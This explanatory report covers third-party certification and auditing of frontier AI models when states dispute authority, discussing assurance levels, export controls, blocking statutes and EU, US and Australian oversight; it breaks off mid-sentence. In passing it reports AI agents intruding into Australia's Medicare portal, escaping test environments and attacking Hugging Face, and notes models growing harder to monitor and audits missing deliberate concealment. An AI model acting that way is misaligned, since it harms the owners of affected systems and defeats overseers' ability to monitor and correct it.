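# Third-party certification of AI systems when states dispute who has authority over them

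## What is third-party certification, and what gives it standing?

Third-party certification is a formal statement that something meets a stated standard, made by a body that neither supplies nor uses it. Buyers and regulators often rely on such statements. In the United States, a radio transmitter needs a certificate from a private body approved by the Federal Communications Commission, and the Environmental Protection Agency relies on independent certifiers to verify that products qualify for its Energy Star efficiency label. Some researchers now want a similar arrangement for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An outside body would examine a model and the company behind it, and people who cannot check for themselves could rely on its verdict.

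A government with power over the developer's offices or the machines that hold the model (a host state) may claim final authority over the system or over who may inspect it. A government in whose territory people use the system (a market state) may restrict its sale or decline to accept the certificate. How much such a dispute damages the certificate depends on what gave the certificate its standing.

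### The vocabulary of assessment

An evaluation tests what a model can or will do, such as whether it can write working code to exploit a software flaw or whether it deceives its users. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that a test does not attest to anything by itself. It produces information that somebody may later use as grounds for a statement. A laboratory that publishes a model's score on a hacking benchmark has therefore not certified the model.

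An audit covers more than testing. The auditor compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria, using records and interviews as well as tests, and often has access to evidence that the public cannot see. For AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the auditor should look at the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still miss the danger. For example, staff may use a less guarded version of a well-behaved public chatbot internally, or the model files behind a secure public interface may be poorly protected.

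ISO and IEC (2025), the two international bodies whose vocabulary most certifiers share, define certification in a draft guide as a third-party attestation. An attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that an object has been shown to meet the requirements. They add that this statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

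In certification, "third party" has a stricter meaning than in ordinary speech. It refers only to a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object being assessed. The first party is the provider, and a consultant who works under the provider's control also counts as first-party. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as purchasers do. The ISO/IEC scheme also counts regulators who enforce product law on the public's behalf as second parties. Under these definitions, a defence ministry that tests a model it means to buy is a second party, however good its laboratory. If the ministry also controls the developer, it is closer to a first party.

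### How a certificate comes about

Certification first requires a written standard. Its requirements can be as exact as a pressure limit or as loose as "safe to use", and the certificate covers only what the standard covers. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers only a coffee pot's cord cannot give confidence in the pot's electrical safety, because the heating element can also hurt someone. For AI, this step is unsettled. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international group of specialists, criticizes early drafts of AI standards for describing how a company should make its decisions with little direction on what the decisions should achieve. The group wanted governments or intergovernmental bodies to supply the aims. When two governments claim authority over the same system, it is unclear whose aims would apply.

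An assessor then examines the object by selecting samples, running tests, reading records and talking to staff. Someone reviews this evidence and decides whether it is good enough, and ISO/IEC treat that decision as the defining act of the process. The decision matters because the statement that follows can cover the entire object, including parts the assessor never sampled.

The certifier, which may also be the assessor, issues the certificate. The certificate may expire on a fixed date, or the certifier may keep it valid through surveillance, which means repeating some of the checks. In the United States, certifiers of radio transmitters must obtain samples from suppliers or shops, test them and report to the Federal Communications Commission every year. A certifier also needs rules for suspending or withdrawing a certificate when the object no longer conforms.

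The usual reason to trust a certifier is that an accreditor, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, has vouched for it. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditors attest to their own compliance with the standard for accreditors, which is a first-party statement, and other accreditors then check them through peer evaluation. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, has run the worldwide arrangement by which accreditors accept one another's work. It took over from two older associations. ISO/IEC list governments, contracts and market acceptance among the possible sources of an accreditor's authority. Market acceptance in effect means that an accreditor has authority once enough people treat it as having some.

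At the far end, a buyer or regulator who has seen none of the evidence relies on the result.

### Four conditions, and what happens without each

A certificate has standing when people who took no part in the assessment act on it. That takes four things:

- **Access:** the assessor sees what it must see.
- **Independence:** the subject cannot dictate the finding.
- **Recognition:** others accept the certificate.
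- **Consequence:** having the certificate, or losing it, matters.

In an invented example, a company called Calder, in the country of Arden, builds a model called Heron, which hospitals in another country, Belmar, want to use. The certification standard requires that Heron give no useful help with cyberattacks and that Calder guard the model's weights against theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An outside certifier finds that both requirements are met and issues a certificate for one year. Belmar's health ministry allows hospitals to buy only certified models.

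Without access, a certifier that issues a certificate is vouching for more than anyone has checked. If Arden's security ministry bars foreigners from seeing Heron's internals or visiting the site where Calder keeps the weights, the certifier can still test Heron through the public chat window, and Heron may refuse every harmful request. But the certifier cannot tell whether Heron would refuse with its filters switched off, and it has only Calder's word that the weights are protected against theft.

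An auditor needs to see more when it has more doubt to remove. Brundage and colleagues set out four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), each of which can miss different things.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of one system, safety filters on or off; weeks to a few months | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
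| AAL-2 | Partial view of internals, some logs, staff interviews; months | Faults in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Full view of all models and of company decisions; several years | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks down to the hardware, short-notice visits, several separate teams | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

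The certifier in the example, which works through a chat window, does not reach even AAL-1, the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that audits at the top two levels cost several million dollars a year. They think something like AAL-4 might eventually be necessary if the United States and China wanted to verify each other's compliance with shared safety standards.

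They also say that an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company withholds evidence without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. This works less well when a state forbids the disclosure. Calder can truthfully say that Arden's law prevents it from giving the auditor access. Arden might issue the same order whether Heron was safe or dangerous, so the refusal is weak evidence about the model.

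A certifier with full access may still lack independence. Calder might pay its fees and be able to hire a more agreeable rival next year, or Arden's government might appoint its director and be able to dismiss her. The certifier's finding might well be correct, but Belmar's ministry can't tell, because the certifier would have issued the same certificate either way. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as cases of what can follow when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors free of political as well as commercial influence, and a government can influence a certifier without paying it. However, the safeguards in their executive summary (disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, cooling-off periods for staff who change sides, and other ways of paying auditors) mostly address commercial influence.

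Access and independence can also conflict. The same authors think auditors at AAL-4 would probably need government involvement to see national security information, and might need security clearances. A host state that grants the clearances partly chooses the auditors. The authors suggest that such teams may need members from several jurisdictions, which would help as long as the host state agreed to clear them.

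The certifier may do thorough and honest work, but without recognition Belmar will ignore it. Belmar may not trust the accreditor behind the certifier, or it may hold that no foreign body may judge what its hospitals use. World trade rules, as Carnahan and Phelps describe them, encourage a country to accept another's assessment results where possible, provided it is satisfied that the other's procedures give assurance equivalent to its own. The importing country makes that judgement, so the rules do not settle whether Belmar must accept the certifier's work. Even the worldwide arrangement among accreditors needs governments to take it up, so Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated asks regulators to prepare to refer to it in their laws.

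The easiest condition to overlook is that a certificate must have consequences. Suppose everyone agrees the certificate is sound, but Belmar's ministry drops its purchasing rule, so hospitals buy whichever model is cheapest. When the certifier finds that Calder has grown careless with the weights and withdraws the certificate, Calder's sales do not change, and the next year it does not apply. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group argues that certifiers, standards writers and applicants all have to invest before a certificate exists, and that none will without some sign of demand. That demand could come from public purchasing rules or from insurers who charge less for audited models, both of which Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring. It could also come from a law that closes a market to uncertified systems.

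Access is the condition a host state can most easily deny. Market states have more control over recognition and consequence. Either kind of state can undermine a certifier's independence if it has some power over the certifier.

### Why a model is harder to certify than a ship or a reactor

ISO/IEC advise that a certificate should identify its object unambiguously. This is easy enough for ships and reactors. A ship is a single hull with a name on it, so the surveyor who certified it can find it again, and a reactor does not move.

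Model weights are a file that can be copied exactly. Calder can hold one copy at home, place another in a customer's data centre and lose a third to a thief. A digital fingerprint could confirm that all three are the same weights, but it would not make the certificate true of all of them, because much of what the certifier approved lies outside the file, in the filters, the monitoring and the checks on who may log in. Brundage and colleagues point out that a thief can run stolen weights without any of these safeguards. Their proposal covers only models whose weights the developer keeps private, since a model that anyone may download raises different problems.

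A subtler difficulty is that a system can change after testing. Refitting a ship or replacing a reactor's parts is slow and hard to hide, but an AI company can alter its product in an afternoon without changing the weights, by rewriting the standing instructions, loosening a filter, letting the model use a new tool, or routing some users to a different version. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. ISO/IEC already advise certifiers to specify how much an object may change before someone must reassess it, and for a frontier model that limit would have to be tight. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They would match the frequency of checks to the pace of change, with deep reviews of management once or twice a year, another review after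 each new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the live service.

This creates a political problem that gets little attention in the technical proposals. A ship's surveyor only needs to board now and then, but a model's certifier needs a connection that stays open, and a host state that tolerated one inspection can close that connection at any time. The certificate then becomes less reliable over time, even if nobody formally revokes it.

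The remaining difference is that an AI system can serve a country without entering it. A ship must enter a port to unload, so the country that wants to inspect it will eventually have it within reach. Heron can serve a hospital in Belmar from a building in Arden, with only text crossing the border. Belmar can test the answers, roughly as an ordinary customer can. To examine more than that, it must send people to Arden, where export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see, as Brundage and colleagues note of AI companies in general. If Calder has machines in another country, it can also move the service there without the hospital noticing, and the certifier would then need permission from a government that had no part in the original arrangement.

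## On what grounds can a state claim authority over an AI system?

Several governments can have a lawful claim over the same model at once, and international law has no single test for choosing between them. The Permanent Court of International Justice distinguished between making a rule and enforcing it in the 1927 *Lotus* case, which arose after a French steamer sank a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people. The court held that Turkey could apply its criminal law to the French officer on watch because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish vessel, but that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey was able to try the officer because his ship had gone on to Constantinople, where the police arrested him.

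A parliament can pass a law that requires inspection of a model anywhere in the world. To enforce it, the government needs something within its reach, such as the company's machines, offices, bank accounts or employees, or a market that the company wants to keep.

### The grounds one by one

Territory is the oldest ground for claiming authority, and claims based on it are usually the easiest to enforce. A state's law applies to whatever is in its territory, whoever owns it. Police with a warrant can enter a data centre, and a ministry can cut its power or refuse a visa to a foreign inspector. If the system's weights are stored there, the state can seize that copy, but this gives it no control over copies elsewhere. The seized copy may also be useless if the company has encrypted it and keeps the key abroad.

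A state may also regulate its own nationals wherever they act, including companies incorporated under its law. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from US-based technology companies even when the data is stored overseas. The company retrieves the data itself, so no American official has to enter a foreign building. The Act covers data held by communications and cloud providers, which could include records of what customers typed into an AI model, or model weights that a foreign developer has stored with an American cloud company. In November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to defend the Act abroad, according to a cable seen by Reuters and described in Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law that lets US access American tech*. According to the cable, requests under the Act go through judicial review, whereas Chinese law requires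 companies to hand over data without effective appeal.

A third ground is the effect of conduct abroad. In a 1945 antitrust case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, American courts accepted that a state may regulate foreign conduct that is meant to affect its market and does so. The EU AI Act applies a related idea by covering developers who place models on the EU market, wherever they are established. Effects can also arise without a sale. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI told the portal's operator only in September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government began considering whether the intrusion broke Australian law. The agent ran on a prototype still in training, so Australia's claim rests on what happened to its computers.

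Export control gives a state authority over technology that leaves its territory or reaches foreigners. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can be a conversation, or an inspection that reveals the technology. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. A British auditor who reads controlled training code in San Francisco may therefore have received an export to Britain, and one who reads it in Dubai may have received a re-export to Britain.

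The company needs a licence only if the regulations control that technology for that country, and published information is exempt. An auditor who sends prompts and reads the answers would not ordinarily receive technology in this sense, but one who studies the model's internals or training code might. The audits that provide the most assurance are therefore the most likely to need government permission. US policy on controlling the weights themselves has changed. A rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In June 2026 the government went further and barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports.

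Under the executive order that governs most American classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, commissioned it or controls it, so a private company's model does not become secret just because it is powerful. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts data on their design even when a private person works it out independently. A certifier testing whether a model can help design a warhead may therefore need a clearance to read the test questions and another to read the model's answers. The government could also classify its own version of a model, or its own test results, while the commercial version stayed on sale.

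The remaining ground is ownership. Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, so it can decide, without passing a law, who examines them. Even a small stake can give a state influence. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. State ownership can also protect a developer from other governments, since courts are generally reluctant to seize a foreign state's property unless the state uses it for commerce.

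### China's claim over TikTok's algorithm

The dispute over TikTok shows how much a state can do with export control alone. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later, China's commerce and science ministries revised their list of technologies that need a licence to leave the country. One addition was technology for pushing personalised information to users based on data analysis, a description that fits TikTok's recommendation algorithm well. ByteDance now needed the Chinese government's permission to include the algorithm in the sale Trump had ordered.

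In 2024 the US Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. A sale would not count if the American business kept cooperating with ByteDance to run a recommendation algorithm. A buyer could comply by giving up the algorithm, but the app would be worth much less without it. In 2025 the US and Chinese governments reached an arrangement that, according to Chinese officials, included a licence to use the algorithm. The joint venture that took over the American service in January 2026 committed to retraining the algorithm on American users' data.

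Before the 2024 law, TikTok had offered to let Oracle, an American software company, act as an outside inspector, reviewing its source code and watching for tampering. The US government told the courts that this was not enough. It said the code ran to two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years, during which the code would keep changing. The US, as the market state, declined to rely on the inspection even though China had not blocked it.

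### One model under three governments

Suppose a company in California builds a model, runs it in a data centre in a Gulf state and sells access to businesses in the European Union. It rents the data centre and employs a few technicians there, while its engineers in California control the software remotely. A certifier based in Paris wants to examine the model's internals and visit the machines.

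| | Grounds | What it can order | What it can enforce by itself | What it needs others for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nationality, export control, possibly secrecy | Withhold the weights or internals from foreigners; hand over data; suspend the service | Fines and prosecution at home; refusal of further chip licences | Entry to the Gulf site |
| Gulf state | Territory; ownership, if it has a stake | Keep inspectors out; hand over local data; keep the service running | Seizure of machines, loss of power, arrest of local staff | Encryption keys and updates held in California |
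| European Union | Effects in its market | Provide documents; allow an evaluation; stop selling | Removal from its market; fines collected from assets in the EU | Entry to the Gulf site or the California offices |

The certifier needs all three governments to permit or at least tolerate the work, and none of them can make the other two cooperate. The United States may have to license the release of technical information to a French citizen, the Gulf state has to admit her, and the EU has to accept the result.

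Some of these orders could conflict. An American court might demand the records of a German customer while the EU's data protection law bars the company from handing personal data to a foreign court without an international agreement. The US government might order the company to suspend the service while the Gulf government, whose hospitals use it, orders the company to keep it running. In that case the US has more useful control, because the engineers who can switch off the model are subject to US law, while the Gulf state could seize the machines and still have no working service.

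An American company can escape a European order to allow an inspection by leaving the EU, which is easier than ceasing to be American. If American and European demands conflict, the company would probably obey the US and give up some sales, unless it earns so much in Europe that it lobbies Washington for an exception.

Companies may also face pressure that has no clear legal basis. According to Hindustan Times, President Trump vowed in November 2026 to tax American companies that build data centres in other countries, but did not explain what authority he would use. Such a threat could influence where a company puts its machines, and so which government has the territorial claim, before any court has ruled on it.

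### Blocking statutes and comity

A blocking statute is a law that forbids people to comply with another state's orders. The European Union adopted one in 1996, after the United States imposed sanctions that reached European companies trading with Cuba and Iran. It forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, unless the European Commission grants an exemption. It also bars European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses they cause. It covers only the listed laws, so an American order about a model's weights would fall outside it unless the EU extended the list.

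In practice, the EU's blocking statute has offered companies limited protection. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway. After Telekom Deutschland cancelled its contracts with an Iranian bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the bank could invoke the statute against the company. But the German court also had to consider whether undoing the cancellation would disproportionately cost Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States.

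Other blocking statutes apply more directly to an auditor's files. A French law of 1968, broadened in 1980, forbids people to send commercial or technical documents as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through channels set by treaty. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A certifier that keeps its working papers in a country with such a law might therefore be unable to give them to a foreign regulator investigating a certificate.

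France's SecNumCloud certification for cloud providers is also intended to keep foreign jurisdiction out. It restricts where a provider can have its headquarters and how much of it non-European shareholders may own, so that foreign governments cannot easily compel it to hand over data. Even excellent security at an American provider would not resolve a buyer's concern about the CLOUD Act. Rubio's cable named SecNumCloud and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act as threats to American companies' access to government and critical infrastructure contracts.

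Comity is the practice by which courts take account of another state's laws and interests out of respect for that state, though they are not strictly bound to. In 1987 the US Supreme Court decided the leading American case on comity and evidence, in which a French aircraft maker cited France's 1968 blocking statute when the other side requested its documents. The Court held that the statute did not remove an American court's power to order the documents. It told judges to consider how important and specific the request was, where the information originated, whether there was another way to get it, and which state's interests would suffer more.

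Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask a judge to cancel an order for a customer's data if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and compliance would risk breaking the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements.

Comity is unlikely to help a certifier much against an export-control order. Judges weigh foreign interests in the cases before them, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the statutory rules under which people challenge agencies in court. The official who decides whether a French auditor may see a model's internals has no general duty to consider how a refusal would harm French interests.

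### Who is in dispute with whom

A certifier that loses access needs to know who is really in dispute, because that determines who could restore it.

In a dispute between states, two governments give the same company incompatible instructions. The company cannot resolve the dispute through any concession of its own, so the governments have to negotiate an exception, a licence or a treaty. The certifier can do little except offer terms that both governments might accept.

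A dispute between a state and a developer is simpler than one between states. When the state wants something the company would rather not provide, a court, a fine or a licence condition can settle the matter. Australia's dispute with OpenAI has been of this kind, and fairly mild. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, from the United States to answer a parliamentary inquiry, and told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory incident reporting. The dispute changes if the company's home government takes its side. In November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling his staff, for the fourth time, to oppose efforts to regulate, criticise or replace big American technology companies.

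A state can also dispute an international body's right to judge anything within its borders. The outcome then depends on what the state has consented to. A treaty can oblige a state to admit inspectors, but a state that never signed has no such obligation, and one that did sign may be able to withdraw.

Finally, two governments may both claim the land where the data centre stands. An inspector who applies to one of them for a permit appears to accept that government's claim, so the other may reject the certificate regardless of its findings about the model.

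A developer that does not want an audit has an incentive to say that its government forbids it, which makes the company's own objection look like a dispute between states. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 2018, when Chinese vitamin C producers accused of price-fixing said that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and China's government supported them. The Court held that American judges should give a foreign government's account of its own law respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive. A certifier could similarly check a developer's claim by asking to see the government's order and the company's licence application. If the company never applied for a licence, its own reluctance may be what is preventing the audit.

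### Attempts to settle authority in advance

Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement in June 2017 that settled who has authority over one set of computers. Estonia, worried about cyberattacks and invasion, keeps copies of essential state records, such as its land and population registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg known as a data embassy. The site is not part of a diplomatic mission, so ordinary diplomatic law might not have protected it. The agreement therefore protects it expressly, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search the premises without Estonia's consent.

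If a model ran in a data embassy, a certifier's inspector would need the guest state's permission more than the host state's. That could help if the guest state favoured inspection, but it could also use its immunity to keep inspectors out. The Estonian arrangement was unusually easy because it involved two friendly EU members and one government's own records. A private company's model with customers in many countries would raise claims that two governments could not waive on their own.

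Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. It would allow foreign law to apply in three kinds of hub. A private hub would be a data centre used exclusively by a foreign government, and an extended hub would be run by a company under an agreement with a foreign government. In both, the foreign state's law would apply under a treaty with Saudi Arabia. In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state. That state's courts could make orders about the data with help from Saudi courts.

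In the three-government example, an extended hub under American law would remove most of the Gulf state's legal claims and strengthen Washington's. It would not help the French certifier if her difficulty was an American export licence. The host would also keep physical control of the site, so the guest state would have to trust the host not to end or ignore the agreement in a crisis.

### Australia's conditions for entry

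Australia has been working on its own terms for AI developers since the Medicare intrusion. A joint parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August 2026, sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also recommended requiring companies that train frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, early access to new models, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

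These proposals rest on different grounds. Early access is a territorial condition that applies only to companies that train in Australia. The country can offer them advantages such as land and renewable energy, and OpenAI is already involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney. But a developer that objects to the Signals Directorate seeing its models early can train them elsewhere and still serve Australian customers. The duties on evaluation and incident reporting reach further because they apply to companies that operate in the Australian market.

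The Australian government took up part of the advice on 10 November. It announced that it would legislate duties for every frontier AI company that wishes to operate in Australia, including having its models independently evaluated and reporting incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties. When Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) summarised the plan, there was no draft law, no start date and no threshold for which models the law would cover.

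Officials said the Australian AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department, would carry out the plan's "independent" assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute would be independent of OpenAI but not of the Australian government, so its work would be closer to a second-party check than to third-party certification. This applies even more strongly to an intelligence agency, which may have its own uses for a model's hacking skills and reasons to keep its findings secret.

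A smaller episode raised the question of political influence when independent senator David Pocock said that an adviser in the prime minister's office had marked up the committee's letter before it was sent. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the news agency AAP saw the notes, which included several suggestions and the word "fine" beside some passages. The committee's two leaders insisted that it was working independently. The notes do not show that the government dictated the recommendations, but a foreign state asked to rely on an Australian assessment might want to know whether the prime minister's office would read it first.

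The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, makes 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law by itself. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wants embedded evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a lab's systems and activities. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using what companies must disclose about possible unauthorised activity to penalise them, although regulators could still investigate independently. That would give companies less reason to say as little as possible to the people examining them.

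For labs that train abroad, the committee suggests meeting the same requirements through the network of national AI safety institutes and related organisations. Australian evaluators would not need to enter a Californian office, but Australia would depend on whatever access the other institutes can get. The committee also heard that foreign export controls can cut off access to models, even when a close ally imposes them. Australia experienced this in June, when, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission*, its researchers and companies lost access to the most advanced American models. An institute in the network could lose access in the same way, and Australia would have no authority to restore it.

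## Who audits or certifies frontier AI now?

Most of the bodies that examine frontier models today do not certify them. Government institutes test models before release and give their findings to the developer. Private evaluators work under contracts that are seldom public. The European Commission can examine a model to check whether its developer has broken the law, and Chinese officials decide whether developers may release a chatbot to the public. Some AI developers hold certificates from accredited certifiers, but these cover how a company manages its AI work, not the models themselves.

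### How far outside auditors get

In December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to frontier models as ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few government institutes had tried deeper access, such as reading a model's written reasoning or a company's internal documents. Developers could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what was published. Some mentioned outside evaluators in their reports without naming them. Companies often updated their systems without letting anyone repeat the tests.

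AI Assurance Levels (AALs) roughly measure how strong a conclusion an audit can support. Their authors count a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level. An auditor at this level takes most of the company's statements on trust. After three weeks, it might conclude that it had found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

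At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using, so it could confirm, for example, that the company had followed its own release rules for a particular product. An AAL-3 auditor watches how the company uses its computing power, so it could say that nobody had secretly trained a model above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor's conclusion would hold even if well-resourced people were trying to cheat. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

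The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It also points out that existing laws mostly require companies to have safety policies but say little about what those policies must achieve. Even with more access, an auditor may therefore have little to check a company against except the company's own promises.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models, and only the high-risk rules provide for certificates. A system is high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or biometric identification, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. Some of these systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments.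 The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. Providers of most recruitment, education and credit-scoring systems do not use one, because the Act lets them do the assessment themselves.

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body can demand technical documentation and the data used for training and testing. If those are not enough, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters, giving its reasons. Its certificate is valid throughout the EU for up to four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and a provider that needs one cannot lawfully sell the system there without it. The Act also lets assessment bodies in other countries do this work if their country has an agreement with the EU.

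This scheme covers a frontier model only as part of somebody's product. A German company that builds a diagnostic device on an American model probably cannot show the notified body the model's parameters, because it has never had them. The Act requires the American developer to give its business customers documentation, but a notified body could ask for much more. None of this is pressing yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

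The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents and, if these leave doubts, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or for further access, including to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine. Fines for breaches such as poor safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

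On paper, these are the strongest powers any market state has over a frontier model. A favourable finding would mean that a company had complied with EU rules, but it would not be a certificate, because the Commission enforces the law on the public's behalf and is therefore a second party in ISO/IEC's terms. It is also still developing the means to examine models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

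Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models. They may skip this testing if the model resembles one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The company picks the evaluators, arranges their access and normally pays them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code.

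ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has described external testing as an obligation under the Act itself. That goes further than the Act's articles, which require the developer of a very capable model to evaluate it, and its preamble, which allows for internal or external testing. The difference could matter for Meta, which declined to sign the code in 2025 and might argue that its own staff's tests were enough.

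#### The information requests of August and November

The AI Office first used its investigatory powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August. The Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In separate requests, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, monitoring after release and the use of independent evaluators.

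In early November the AI Office was still analysing the companies' responses. On 6 November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

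Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Information requests are of limited use in that situation because a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. They wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

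Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some say it applies only to models already on the market, and the agents that escaped were running in tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who partly agreed. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is in testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the courts agree, the Commission could investigate an unreleased model after an accident but would have trouble inspecting it beforehand. That would leave a large gap, because developers often run their most capable systems internally before releasing them.

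### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. The government pays for its own testers, developers take part voluntarily, and a bad result does not prevent release. In June, President Trump ordered a further voluntary process for examining models before release.

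Brundage and colleagues say that testing by CAISI and its British counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Developers have little influence over such institutes, but the institutes' own governments have a great deal, so a foreign government deciding whether to rely on CAISI's judgement would have to consider who directs it. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as CAISI's director after four days, and the administration then appointed Chris Fall.

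The arrangement closest to a private audit is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

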